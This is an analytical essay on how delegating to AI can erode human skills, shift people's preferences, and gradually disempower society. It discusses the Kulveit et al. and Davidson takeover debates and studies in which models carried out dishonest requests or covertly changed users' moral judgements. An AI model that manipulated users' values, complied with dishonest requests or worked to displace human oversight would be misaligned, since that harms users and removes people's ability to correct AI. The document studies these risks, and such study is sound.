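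The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the group without it 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works and Shen did the research as a fellow. The difference is about three quarters of a standard deviation (p = 0.01). It was largest on debugging questions, probably because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. The assistant didn't make its users significantly faster on average. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so it had little to gain from this result.

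Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the assistant's users by how they had worked with it.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
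| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who delegated everything finished first and learned little. The two with the highest average also let the assistant write their code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result. People may be able to hand over the writing and still learn, though two people are far too few to establish this. Participants also chose their own approach, so the ones who asked good questions might have learned more whatever approach they used.

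The trial lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight afterwards, so it didn't measure how much either group remembered a month later. It also didn't measure whether programmers lose skills they already had. Shen and Tamkin suspect that agents would harm learning more than a chat assistant does, because their users don't have to think about how to phrase a question, but they didn't test an agent.

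Their pilot studies showed how readily people turn to AI, although they were not designed to measure this. In the first, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter did so despite explicit warnings. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings.

### Whether later checks catch less

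A programmer who can't debug Trio code is probably worse at spotting faults in an agent's Trio code, but nobody in the trial went on to review an agent's work. The Polish doctors were examining patients themselves, not checking the software's findings. Inferring that people with weaker skills will check AI work less well assumes that the skills of doing a job and checking it fade together. But checking could be easier than doing, or the systems could improve faster than their supervisors decline, so that even weaker checks would let fewer errors through.

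Records of AI use don't help much in detecting whether people are losing skills. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and carried minimal risk. Across all subjects, the paper's estimates imply that fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. But a conversation in which a programmer asks for working code and gets it would look harmless even if the programmer could no longer debug a year later.

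Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that usage data in general show people using expertise they already have, but can't show whether they are acquiring more. She argues that present measurements can't establish whether AI has eroded skills across whole populations, and proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to tests they take without AI.

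### Skills that people have given up before

Even if every step of the sequence is real, it might not matter. Lee and colleagues recall that Socrates objected to writing, the abbot Trithemius to printing, and arithmetic teachers to calculators. Most adults today would struggle with long division, and many drivers would struggle to cross an unfamiliar city with a paper map, but few of them have less control over their lives as a result. Navigation apps even increase drivers' agency by letting them reach more places. A programmer who never learns Trio may be no worse off than a driver who never learns to read a map.

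This is a good answer for many of the skills that Shen and Tamkin tested, but a less convincing one for setting goals and judging whether somebody has met them. A driver whose app leads to the wrong town will notice on arrival, and anyone who doubts a calculator can try another one. The bakery's owner has no comparable way to check whether it was right to stop baking bread. The consequences may take years to appear, and whether they are good depends partly on what the owner cares about, so an outside expert can't look up the answer.

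People also use judgement to supervise everything else they have delegated. Someone who can't do arithmetic still decides what to add up, and can suspect a mistake when the bill for two coffees comes to £90. But a bakery owner who has lost the habit of asking whether more deliveries are a good thing can't tell when the agent has gone wrong, and would also find it harder to notice that they had lost the habit. Bainbridge wrote that plant operators develop knowledge of how a process behaves only by using that knowledge and seeing the results. The owner may learn what they want from the bakery in much the same way, by deciding whether to take an awkward wedding order.

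People have always delegated judgement. Patients trust doctors to choose treatments, and the owners of large companies can't do most of their employees' jobs. They keep control because they can ask another doctor or hire an auditor, which works as long as someone else has kept the skill. Fan points out that societies have recovered from earlier technological change by developing new skills. A second opinion would be less useful if the second doctor had trained with the same software and never learned to work without it.

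None of these studies measured how far judgement about goals fades with disuse, so this remains unknown. The Polish doctors were still trying to find adenomas, and the programmers knew exactly what their code was supposed to do. The survey by Lee and colleagues, which comes closest to the question, asked 319 workers how they thought critically while using AI. Of these, 125 mentioned checking its output against clear criteria, and six mentioned working out what they wanted from it. The others may have settled their goals without thinking this worth reporting, and there is no earlier survey to show whether the number used to be higher.

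## How a system that serves our intentions can change them

People who delegate a goal may keep all their skills and still end up wanting something different. Suppose an assistant that keeps a family's kitchen stocked also suggests dinners. The family used to cook curries, Sunday roasts and whatever looked good at the market. The assistant suggests curry slightly more often because the ingredients keep well and nobody complains. The family gets used to curry, asks for it more, and stops going to the market. Two years later they want curry five nights a week and the assistant provides it, though it has never disobeyed or misunderstood them.

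AI researchers call a system *intent-aligned* if it tries to do what its principal wants. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew argued in 2023 that a perfectly intent-aligned system could still reduce human agency, and later made a more cautious case in *Position*, a 2024 machine learning conference paper. The problem is easy to miss. Chin and colleagues define control as reliably reaching the goals you set, and by that definition the family that wants only curry and always gets it is in control of its dinners.

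### How serving people could narrow what they want

Mitelut and colleagues start from the premise that people form their intentions partly by interacting with the AI system. They object to the usual picture of alignment, in which people judge what the system does but the system doesn't influence their judgment.

There is good evidence that preferences are generally this changeable. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a classic experiment in which people liked a medical treatment better when they read how many patients survived it than when they read how many died, although the odds were identical. It also cites research showing that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. A family that doesn't much mind what they eat on Tuesdays may therefore come to like the assistant's suggestion partly because they accepted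 it.

Some wants are easier to satisfy than others, and Mitelut and colleagues expect a system with several objectives to trade them off until the easy ones dominate. In one of their illustrations, an AI looks after a mouse in a world of a few squares, which contain food, company, danger and something unknown. The AI removes the danger but also other squares, until the mouse has only what it needs to survive.

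The system can change people's intentions without seeking power or planning to do so. If the assistant learns from how satisfied the family is, and suggesting curry makes them fonder of curry, it learns to suggest more curry.

This step is less secure than the first because people get bored, and an assistant that learns from their satisfaction should detect this. In 2023 Mitelut and colleagues claimed that intent-aligned systems were bound to reduce human agency, but that doesn't follow from the possibility that they might. *Position* makes the weaker claim that long-term agency "may need to be separated and explicitly optimized for", which is much easier to defend.

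Mitelut and colleagues also argue that people lose power as others get better at predicting them, and they discuss research suggesting that brain activity may reveal a choice before the person is aware of making it. But prediction doesn't by itself take anything from a person. A waiter can correctly guess a regular's order, and the regular can still order something else. Prediction becomes a problem when someone uses it to remove those alternatives.

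People might not notice this happening. Mitelut and colleagues suggest that humans evolved the sense of agency, or feeling of control, as a rough guide to their real power, and that it worked well enough while people's intentions stayed closely connected to their well-being. A system that changes those intentions can break the connection and leave the feeling intact. The office worker could discover that the thermostat dial was disconnected by turning it and waiting, but the family can't run a similar test, because the system gives them whatever they ask for.

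### A formula for lost goals

Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems calculate the effect of their actions on people's agency. They define agency as the ability to select future goals that serve one's well-being, without domination by others and with the means to reach those goals. If a person has *k* goals available and *f* is what each goal contributes to their agency, then their total agency is

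F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₖ)

To judge an action, the system predicts the value of each goal afterwards. It counts a goal in full if its value has stayed the same or risen. If the value has fallen, the system multiplies what is left by a penalty factor, ζ (zeta). The adjusted total is

K′ = U₁f′(g₁) + U₂f′(g₂) + … + Uₖf′(gₖ)

where *f′* is the value after the action, and each *U* is either 1 or ζ. In the fullest version, the system adds up these scores for everyone the action affects, and ζ can differ between people and goals.

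Suppose someone has a career, friends and music, each worth 4, for a total of 12. An action would raise the career to 10 and reduce friends and music to 2 each. The plain sum would rise to 14, but with ζ at 0.25, the score is 10 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 11. This is less than the current 12, so the system rejects the action.

The verdict depends on ζ:

| ζ | Score for the action | Verdict, compared with 12 |
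|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 14 | Accept |
| 0.75 | 13 | Accept |
| 0.5 | 12 | Tie |
| 0.25 | 11 | Reject |
| 0 | 10 | Reject |

Mitelut and colleagues allow any value of ζ, including minus infinity for cases where no loss is acceptable. A system with that setting could hardly do anything, because even accepting a job usually makes some other goal harder to reach.

How a designer lists the goals matters as much as ζ does. If career and music count as a single goal called "fulfilling work", its value rises from 8 to 12, and friends is the only goal whose value declines. With ζ at 0.25, the score is 12.5, so the system accepts an action it would reject if career and music were listed separately.

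The formula is also flawed because it penalises what remains of a goal instead of what the person has lost. With ζ at 0.25, reducing friends from 4 to 3.9 lowers the score by about 3 points, while reducing them to 0 lowers it by only 4. If ζ is negative, the system would choose to eliminate a goal it had damaged. At −1, for example, the original action scores 6, but one that wipes out both friends and music scores 10. Subtracting a penalty proportional to each loss would avoid this.

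Mitelut and colleagues want systems to calculate agency separately from their other objectives, but then add the two scores together. The separate calculation makes a loss of agency visible, but the system can still trade that agency for gains on its other objectives. If the original action also scores 3 points on those objectives, its total with ζ at 0.25 is 14, which is now higher than the score for doing nothing.

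### Simulating small nudges

Mitelut and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people who used *temporal-difference learning*. In this method, a learner keeps an estimate of each action's value and adjusts it when the results are better or worse than expected. The simulated people repeatedly chose among four actions that paid off with different probabilities but were worth the same in the long run, so no way of choosing was better than any other. The value of each action also drifted at random.

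The researchers then added an AI system that knew these values perfectly. At each step, it suggested the best action and slightly changed that action's value. In one version, this influence was only 1/200 as strong as the random drift. Even so, after 10,000 steps the simulated person had effectively one action left. Over 100 runs, most of the reward came from a single action. The result was similar when the system kept using the person's original values, a safeguard that other researchers had proposed for recommender systems that polarise their users.

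Such a weak influence could matter because it adds up over many steps. As a rough illustration, 10,000 random steps of size 1 tend to cancel out, typically leaving a value about 100 (the square root of 10,000) away from where it started. A push of 1/200 in the same direction at each step adds up to 50, half the typical random drift, though nobody would notice it at any one step. Feedback presumably accounted for the rest of the effect, because each suggestion made the leading action more valuable and so more likely to be suggested next.

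The simulations show that a tiny, persistent influence can eventually narrow someone's choices, even if the system has exact information about their values. They can't show that real assistants have such an influence, because the researchers built it in. Mitelut and colleagues describe the simulations as relatively trivial.

The model also doesn't distinguish between an option getting better and a person coming to like it more. If an assistant sends a whole neighbourhood to one café, and the café spends the money on better coffee, people who now prefer it haven't lost any agency. The simulated people also earned much more reward with the AI system than without it. They lost something only if unused options are worth having, and nothing in the simulation gave them a reason to value those options.

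### Whether people would ask to keep their options

People often want to keep their options open. Someone may want an assistant to handle dinner but also want to stay able to choose and cook a meal without it. A system that served all of this person's intentions would have to respect both wishes. On this view, agency is one more human value for AI systems to learn and doesn't need a separate score.

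Mitelut and colleagues reply that a system that only weighs agency against other values will sacrifice it, and that human biology sets no firm limit on how far people's values can shift. The worry is reasonable when a wish is weak or unstated. Few families, for example, would think to tell an assistant to make sure they still enjoy going to the market. The worry is less persuasive when someone states the wish clearly and keeps checking that the system respects it. It also applies to Mitelut and colleagues' own method, which adds an agency score to the system's other objectives.

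The objection shows that a system could serve our intentions perfectly without reducing our agency. But actual systems mostly learn from what people request or approve of at the time, which leaves out much of what people intend.

### Who decides what counts as a loss

The change from 4, 4 and 4 to 10, 2 and 2 could describe a gambler who has lost interest in friends and work, or a teenager who has taken up the piano and given up football and video games. With ζ at 0.25, a system would act to prevent both changes. But changing one's goals is part of human agency, and most people who become good at something have neglected something else.

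Someone has to tell the two cases apart. Mitelut and colleagues consider only goals that aim at well-being, but this leaves open which goals those are. That judgment could rest on the values of the people concerned, but a system that influences those people can also change their values. If it rests on the developer's values instead, the system will enforce the developer's idea of a good life.

Mitelut and colleagues would increasingly have AI systems judge whether AI systems are safe, and rely less on live human feedback. They propose this mainly for systems far more intelligent than humans, because they expect safe and truthful communication with such systems to become less and less possible. Relying less on human feedback also fits their view of the sense of agency, since if people feel in control whatever happens, their approval is little evidence that a system is safe.

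It is also paternalistic, because a person who lets a system decide which changes in their life count as losses has handed over something close to the choice of their goals. And if people can't tell whether they have lost agency, they can't check the system's assessment, so they would have to trust the system they were worried about.

In a more modest version, the system would report facts and people would evaluate them. The kitchen assistant could show the family how many different dinners it had suggested each month, and they could decide whether that was a problem. This would work best early on, while they still remembered liking roasts.

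Mitelut and colleagues say they haven't solved most of this. They accept that agency is difficult to compute, though they think a system could compute it without giving explanations that people understand. They also say that nobody knows how biology, psychology and society combine to produce agency, or how even a well-meaning and perfectly trained system should represent human well-being. They present their work as an argument for more research on these questions.

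### Experiments on what people value

A recent experiment offers some evidence that AI systems can unintentionally shift people's priorities. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas. Each participant wrote about three different dilemmas and filled in a questionnaire about their own values after each one.

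For the second dilemma, some participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers had instructed the models to act as thinking partners and not to advocate any values, recommend a decision or settle the dilemma. The other participants read a fixed list of considerations that the researchers had compiled from the same three models.

The questionnaire measured how much people prioritized personal concerns, such as achievement and independence, compared with social ones, such as tradition and caring for others. After the conversations, participants had shifted towards personal concerns by 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire, or about a third to a half of a standard deviation, relative to those who had read the list. Participants shifted in a similar direction with all three models.

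By the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI system, the difference had almost disappeared. Rahman and colleagues also found no sign that participants' values or advice had become more alike. The experiment therefore supports the claim that people's priorities depend partly on their interaction with a system, but not that the system narrows them. Ten minutes is probably too short for that, and the study can't show what happens after years of use.

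The cause of the shift is also unclear. Participants wrote their advice before answering the questionnaire, and the advice contained words and ideas from their conversations. Their own writing may have influenced some of them as much as the model did.

People's opinions of the models didn't predict how far their priorities shifted. Earlier studies that Rahman and colleagues cite suggest more directly that people are poor judges of such influence. People who wrote with an assistant that favoured one side of a debate later leaned towards that side themselves. Most participants in these studies didn't realise that the assistant had affected them, and warning them didn't help.

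In another experiment they describe, a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgements did so in five minutes, and the effect lasted two weeks. Participants found it about as likeable and convincing as a chatbot without those instructions, which did not change people's judgements. None of these studies measured the sense of agency directly, but they make it harder to believe that people would notice an assistant changing what they want.

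### Limiting how far a system can move people

Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will inevitably influence people's preferences, and ask how to govern that influence. Their approach, Constructive Alignment, assumes that preferences change over time and that people form them through interaction with other people, institutions and tools. It also assumes that preferences have layers, from passing urges through practical goals and personal identity to abstract values.

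In their model, the situation a system acts on includes a person's preferences and beliefs as well as the outside world. Each action can change all three, and so can the way the system presents information and options. The system's goal is to improve the person's real well-being, which it can only estimate, while meeting five constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires | In the family's kitchen |
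|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system keeps conflict between layers of preference within a limit | The assistant doesn't keep offering takeaways to a family that is trying to save money |
| Reflective endorsement | People looking back would not strongly prefer that things had gone differently | A year later, the family is glad it ate this way |
| Bounded influence | Preferences stay close to where they would have gone under some baseline | The family's taste for curry doesn't grow too much because of the assistant |
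| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect preferences don't get worse | The assistant doesn't encourage a false belief that frozen vegetables have no vitamins |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what people want, the more it keeps their options open | The assistant doesn't order a year's supply of anything after one good week |

The constraints need each other. A family that has come to love curry will look back with approval, so a system that changes people's preferences thoroughly enough can pass the test of reflective endorsement. Bounded influence is meant to catch such cases. If Δ(t) is the gap at time *t* between a person's expected preferences with the system and under the baseline, then the gaps must stay within a total budget *B*, and no single gap may exceed a maximum δ:

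Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

Suppose the family would have wanted curry two nights a week without the assistant. With it, they want curry 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 4 nights a week in four successive months. The gaps are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, which add up to 5. If the budget is 6 and the maximum gap is 2.5, the assistant is within both limits. If the family's taste then stays the same, the next month adds another 2, and the total of 7 exceeds the budget. The formula keeps counting a lasting change even after the influence has stopped, so over a long enough period an assistant couldn't help someone develop a permanent love of opera without exceeding the budget.

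Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum gap to limit how fast preferences change, but it limits only how far they are from the baseline. A jump to four nights in the first month would satisfy it as well as a gradual increase would.

Kanwal and Tran's approach improves on adding an agency score to a system's other objectives, because the system can't make up for violating a constraint by doing well on another objective. But someone still has to set the tolerances for conflict and regret, the influence budget, and the maximum gap, and choose the baseline. They leave these decisions open and don't claim that their five constraints are the only reasonable ones. They also concede that comparing people with how they would have been without intervention gives the wrong answer in cases such as addiction, where people may need help to change.

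A stricter rule would avoid some of these choices but permit very little. Kanwal and Tran describe a proposal by Carroll and colleagues to accept only policies that are at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences being considered. Inaction always satisfies this rule, so a system following it might often do nothing. Setting ζ to minus infinity would have a similar effect.

### Aiming for a good assistant

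Carroll also co-wrote *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024), which argues that a person's preferences are the wrong target for an assistant with a broad role in their life. Its proposal doesn't depend on measuring how much those preferences have changed.

One possible fix is for the assistant to follow the preferences people would have if they knew more or thought harder. This works when someone would change their mind because they learned something. For example, a parent who would stop buying a sauce if they knew it contained nuts presumably wants the assistant to stop buying it now.

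It doesn't work for what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call genuine value change, in which the later preferences aren't better informed than the earlier ones. People's values can drift, adapt to bad circumstances, or change because they practised an art in order to appreciate it. An assistant that serves only current preferences may end up manipulating them. One that tries to serve a person's past, present and future selves needs a way to weigh them against each other.

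They propose that general-purpose assistants should instead meet the standards of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference in one situation applies in another. It helps people make informed choices between options that are hard to compare, without pretending to know which is best. It respects their values and lets those values change in acceptable ways. It also considers other people and may refuse to help someone harm them.

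This may be more practical than calculating agency, since developers already train models partly on human judgements of whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that such judgements reflect standards for a role more than the raters' personal wishes. They don't think every system needs this approach. In a narrow setting such as buying groceries, people usually know how to weigh quality against cost, so a system can reasonably learn a score for their preferences. The kitchen assistant seems to be a borderline case, because it only buys food but may influence the family's tastes for years.

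A good assistant still has to distinguish acceptable changes in a person's values from unacceptable ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that the distinction isn't obvious. They leave society to decide what the ideal should contain. Unlike ζ or an influence budget, the ideal doesn't require anyone to choose a number, but that also makes it harder to tell when an assistant has fallen short.

The models in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues were instructed to help people reason and leave the decision to them, which resembles part of this ideal, but they still shifted people's priorities. An assistant can apparently leave a decision to someone and still influence it, if only through the considerations it mentions and how long it spends on each. The effect had faded by the next task, when participants worked without AI. But someone who talks to an assistant before every important decision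 might make each one with temporarily altered priorities.

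## How many separate choices to delegate add up across a society

A bakery owner who regrets delegating can switch the agent off and go back to planning the rota by hand. This is harder if every other bakery in town has an agent too. Suppose there are ten bakeries, and any bakery that lets an agent run the whole business takes £90 a day in profit from the other nine, £10 from each. Suppose each owner also values running their own shop at £50 a day.

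| Other bakeries that delegate | Change for an owner who keeps control | Change for an owner who delegates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | +£40 |
| 5 | −£50 | −£10 |
| 9 | −£90 | −£50 |

Each owner is £40 a day better off delegating, whatever the others do. But once all ten delegate, what they take from one another cancels out, so profits return to where they started and every owner has given up something worth £50 a day. This is a *collective action problem*, in which choices that make sense for each person leave everyone worse off.

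The outcome depends on the figures. If agents also cut each bakery's costs by £60 a day, each of the ten owners ends up £10 ahead. But the table includes only owners, not customers or the bakers who lose their jobs.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that many separate choices to delegate to AI could eventually cause humanity to lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen even if no AI system seizes power and each one does exactly what its owner asks.

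### What a firm needs people for

The argument starts from the premise that large institutions mostly give people what they want, though nothing guarantees that they will. People largely produce things for other people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy, and for over a century about 60% of national income has gone to paying for labour.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two reasons why institutions serve people. The first is deliberate pressure, as when a bakery's customers boycott it or its staff strike. The second is that institutions need people to operate. A bakery has to offer wages and conditions that bakers will accept, and a baker who thinks a recipe is unsafe can refuse to make it. Nobody designed this dependence as a safeguard, and its importance is easy to miss because we have never seen an economy without it.

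The next premise is that AI could remove the dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to more complex work. AI may compete with people at nearly every kind of thinking, including the work they would otherwise have moved to. This is a forecast, and a bakery will still need human workers until robots are dexterous enough to replace them. But if it comes true, people will have less influence as both workers and customers, because a strike can't hurt a bakery that employs no bakers, and people without wages have less spending to withdraw in a boycott.

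AI systems may also follow existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. The bakery always stood to gain from signing customers up for a weekly cake they didn't want. A shop assistant might have been too embarrassed to do it, but an AI agent could do it to the whole town. The die-roll experiments give this some support, since language models carried out dishonest requests far more often than people did.

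The town council could step in, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that trouble in one institution tends to spread to others. A rich, automated bakery chain can pay for lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. A successful rescue may also create a new weakness. If the council taxes the chain and pays the former bakers an income, they can eat, but they rely on a government that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and so have less need to answer to their citizens. The comparison is a fair warning, but Norway stayed a democracy after it found oil, so established institutions can sometimes survive such a change.

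If the economy, culture and the state all drift in this way, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. In what the paper calls *relative* disempowerment, a former baker may live comfortably and eat better cake than ever but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In *absolute* disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and the former baker struggles to afford food.

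The conclusion follows only if most of these steps hold over a long period and in many countries. Kulveit and colleagues call the risk substantial but do not quantify it.

### What it costs a firm to hold back

Kulveit and colleagues expect several pressures to make it difficult for a bakery owner who foresees this to keep employing people. Firms that insist on close human oversight will make decisions more slowly than their rivals. A skilled worker takes years to train, while copying an AI system takes only computing power. Employers must also pay workers a minimum wage, make social security contributions and follow safety rules, but they have few equivalent costs when they use software.

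People can speed up automation by expecting it. If a bakery owner expects machines to do the baking in five years, the owner has little reason to take on apprentices now, and young people have little reason to apply. Five years later there are few trained bakers, so the owner needs the machines.

The software company that told its engineers to double their output is a partial example, because human review didn't keep up. But the company set that target itself, and nobody knows whether a rival that reviewed everything would have lost business. Some companies have also shown restraint. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra despite intense competition. And some customers will pay more for bread that a person has made, which gives at least a few bakeries a way to resist competitive pressure.

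There is good reason to think the pressure exists, but very little evidence of how strong it is. The published objections mostly concern its strength.

### Whether owners and officials would stay in charge

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he describes as rough notes, Tom Davidson accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that they would still own businesses. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, competition may push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because anyone can copy them, and governments can tax whatever is left. A bakery owner, for example, can stay competitive by letting an AI agent run the bakery without oversight, and still keep the profits.

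Davidson makes a similar point about governments. He thinks most citizens could lose influence, but he can't see how the people who run the leading states and AI companies would lose theirs unless the AI systems were misaligned. He therefore expects power to become concentrated among a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment has been technically solved is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

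The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that even a small elite would end up with all the AI. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he points out that people were already copying the Chinese company DeepSeek's models very cheaply, and he expects widespread human ownership with many checks and balances. He also asks when humans were ever in control, and sees no argument that AI systems would collude against humans. He says an individual has almost no bargaining power if the rest of society unites against them, but that societies hardly ever do this.

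The objection about collusion doesn't apply, because the argument doesn't require AI systems to cooperate with one another, as Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* explains. In the town with ten bakeries, the agents compete, and only the owners would need to cooperate. Mowshowitz, who largely agrees with the paper, also thinks human ownership won't last, because many people will choose to make their AI systems fully autonomous. That is possible, but competition alone doesn't require it, for the reason Davidson gives.

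David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper, replied to the point about ownership in an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin. He said that before the Industrial Revolution, English aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth. He also said that kings started with absolute power and became figureheads.

These examples show that an owner or ruler can keep a title but lose the influence that came with it. They are weaker evidence that everyone could lose influence at once, because industrialists and parliaments gained much of what aristocrats and kings lost. The change was also not always gradual, as when England's Charles I was beheaded in 1649 after a civil war with Parliament.

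An ordinary pension saver may be a better example for the paper. She owns a tiny part of hundreds of companies and receives income from them, but couldn't name most of them. Chin and colleagues define control as reliably reaching the goals you set. By that definition, she controls her retirement income but hardly anything the companies do. Davidson's argument suggests that people could keep this kind of ownership. Kulveit and colleagues would still count her situation as relative disempowerment if she could not influence what the economy was for.

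Both sides agree that a baker with no shares and no wages could lose most of their economic influence. They disagree about whether anyone else would keep theirs, so the dispute makes less difference to the baker.

### Whether AI systems could represent everyone

If firms and governments have capable agents, ordinary people could have them too. Davidson suggests that giving each person an AI to represent their political interests could fix many of the problems of overseeing an automated state. He also thinks that people might benefit from handing decisions to aligned AI, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and that refusing could be a grave mistake.

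A commenter on Mowshowitz's post argues that a corrigible AI would be an extension of its user, so using one would be more like having prosthetic legs than being carried by someone else. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, agrees that such an AI would address the problem.

Kulveit and colleagues partly agree, since they list faithful AI delegates among possible remedies. But one of them replied to Greenblatt that even perfectly loyal representatives might fail to solve collective action problems. This author was not certain, and said it depends on whether such problems get easier or harder when everyone becomes smarter together. AI diplomats for governments in an arms race might negotiate a settlement, or find more sophisticated ways to commit themselves to threats.

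The author also imagines monkeys who live in a valuable forest beside a city, some of whom have honest human representatives. The representatives can't earn as much as humans who work for themselves, so they and the monkeys gradually become poorer and less powerful. Companies keep bidding for the forest. Eventually even the monkeys who own index funds have to sell their land, and then they go broke paying rent.

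In the arms race, the bakery owners need to reach an agreement, and good representatives could plausibly help. Agents for the ten owners could work out that everyone would be £50 a day better off if nobody delegated, draw up a contract, and easily check that all ten were keeping to it. They would still need a way to bind an eleventh bakery that opened next year. The monkeys, by contrast, lack bargaining power. Even with a brilliant AI negotiator, an unemployed baker has nothing to offer the bakery, although the baker may still have a vote.

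### Whether people would act on a warning

Davidson adds that if alignment is solved, leaders will have truthful assistants that can warn them if they are heading for disaster. A few countries and companies matter most, and they deal with one another repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. Because the process is gradual, people can also study it as it unfolds and respond better than they could today.

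*Gradual Disempowerment* replies that noticing the problem may not be enough, because the pressures on the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another and those who resist get displaced. Each of the ten bakery owners, for example, could fully understand the table at the start of this section and still delegate. A warning would be more useful to the council, which could make one rule for all ten bakeries. Whether warnings help therefore depends on whether someone can still act for everyone, and there may be nobody who can do that for rival countries.

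Davidson also describes how people might stop listening to warnings from AI systems. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and several competing blocs of countries. People who profit from handing over control adopt beliefs that justify it, and they prefer AI systems that play down the danger. Some companies still sell truthful systems, but most people treat those systems' warnings as an attack on their status. Davidson finds this scenario more convincing than he had expected, though still less worrying than AI systems that seek power.

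The experiment by Engelmann and colleagues is a small-scale parallel. Showing people a table of exactly what the program would report didn't make them more honest, but they stood to gain by ignoring the table and risked nothing by doing so. Leaders about to lose their own power would have a much stronger reason to pay attention.

### Losing influence for a while or for good

People have lost influence over institutions many times and regained it. Kulveit and colleagues make the much stronger claim that losing influence to AI could be effectively irreversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* why that claim needs separate evidence.

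They use two quantities. *H* describes how much effective influence people have at a given time, from 0 for none to 1 for a lot. *Q* is the probability of avoiding a permanent loss of influence, given that some hazardous process is under way:

Q = P(no permanent loss of influence | hazardous process)

The probability of permanent loss is therefore 1 − Q. Sienicki and Sienicki give no calibrated way to measure either quantity, but invented figures for two towns show why the two quantities can differ.

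| Town | H | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Agents run every bakery, but owners can cancel the contracts and the local college still trains bakers | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Owners still approve major decisions, but the last bakers are retiring and the contracts can't be cancelled | 0.7 | 0.3 |

People in the second town have more influence today but a 70% chance of losing it for good. Someone who measured only current influence would mistakenly worry about the first town.

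According to Sienicki and Sienicki, people can have meaningful influence without supervising every action, as long as they can challenge decisions, revise important goals and change the arrangements that govern AI. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control amounts to permanent disempowerment. Anyone who claims that a loss is permanent has to explain why no realistic way of restoring influence remains.

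Kulveit and colleagues offer an explanation of how a loss of human influence could become permanent. People have traditionally regained influence by striking, refusing orders or threatening to revolt, which works because institutions need people. A government with automated police and soldiers wouldn't need anyone's obedience to enforce its orders, and it might predict and stop a protest before it began. This is plausible, but it depends on governments building such forces and on voters and courts failing to stop them first.

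Davidson's advice to respond as problems emerge is harder to follow if people lose the means to respond before most of them feel any harm. Mowshowitz quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who put an irrecoverable loss of control 1 to 5 years away and human extinction 10 to 20 years away. These are one person's guesses, but if the order is right, life could still seem fairly normal after it is too late to change course.

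### How much AI research people have delegated

Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting such a drift early by measuring, among other things, what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make. AI companies now publish some related figures about their own research. They are a useful case because they compete fiercely and have access to the most capable systems.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That figure was measured in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude does this work under human supervision. Also in September, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says that "people still set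 our research priorities".

Of the four levels of delegation, OpenAI's intern fits the one where people choose the goal and the AI has some freedom over the means, since nobody could list every step of several days' research in advance. Anthropic's 26% figure is most naturally read as referring to the same level, with Claude taking charge of a piece of work whose purpose people have set or approved. The figure doesn't show that Claude decides what Anthropic should research, although the word "leads" may suggest that highest level of delegation.

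The percentage measures how much work Claude leads, not how much authority it has. It could keep rising even if people chose every research goal. People could also begin to accept whatever Claude suggested doing next while the percentage stayed at 26%.

Both companies are reporting on themselves, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. They also have mixed incentives, because a high figure may impress investors but alarm regulators. Even if the figures are accurate, we can't tell from them whether competition forced the companies to delegate. Claude's share could have grown so quickly only because the model got better at research.

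It would be more informative to know how often researchers reject a direction Claude proposes, and whether they can give their own reasons for accepting one. A research director who picks the next project based on results Claude chose to collect still sets the priorities, but Claude has already influenced which projects look promising.

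## When to delegate a goal, and how to keep the power to change it

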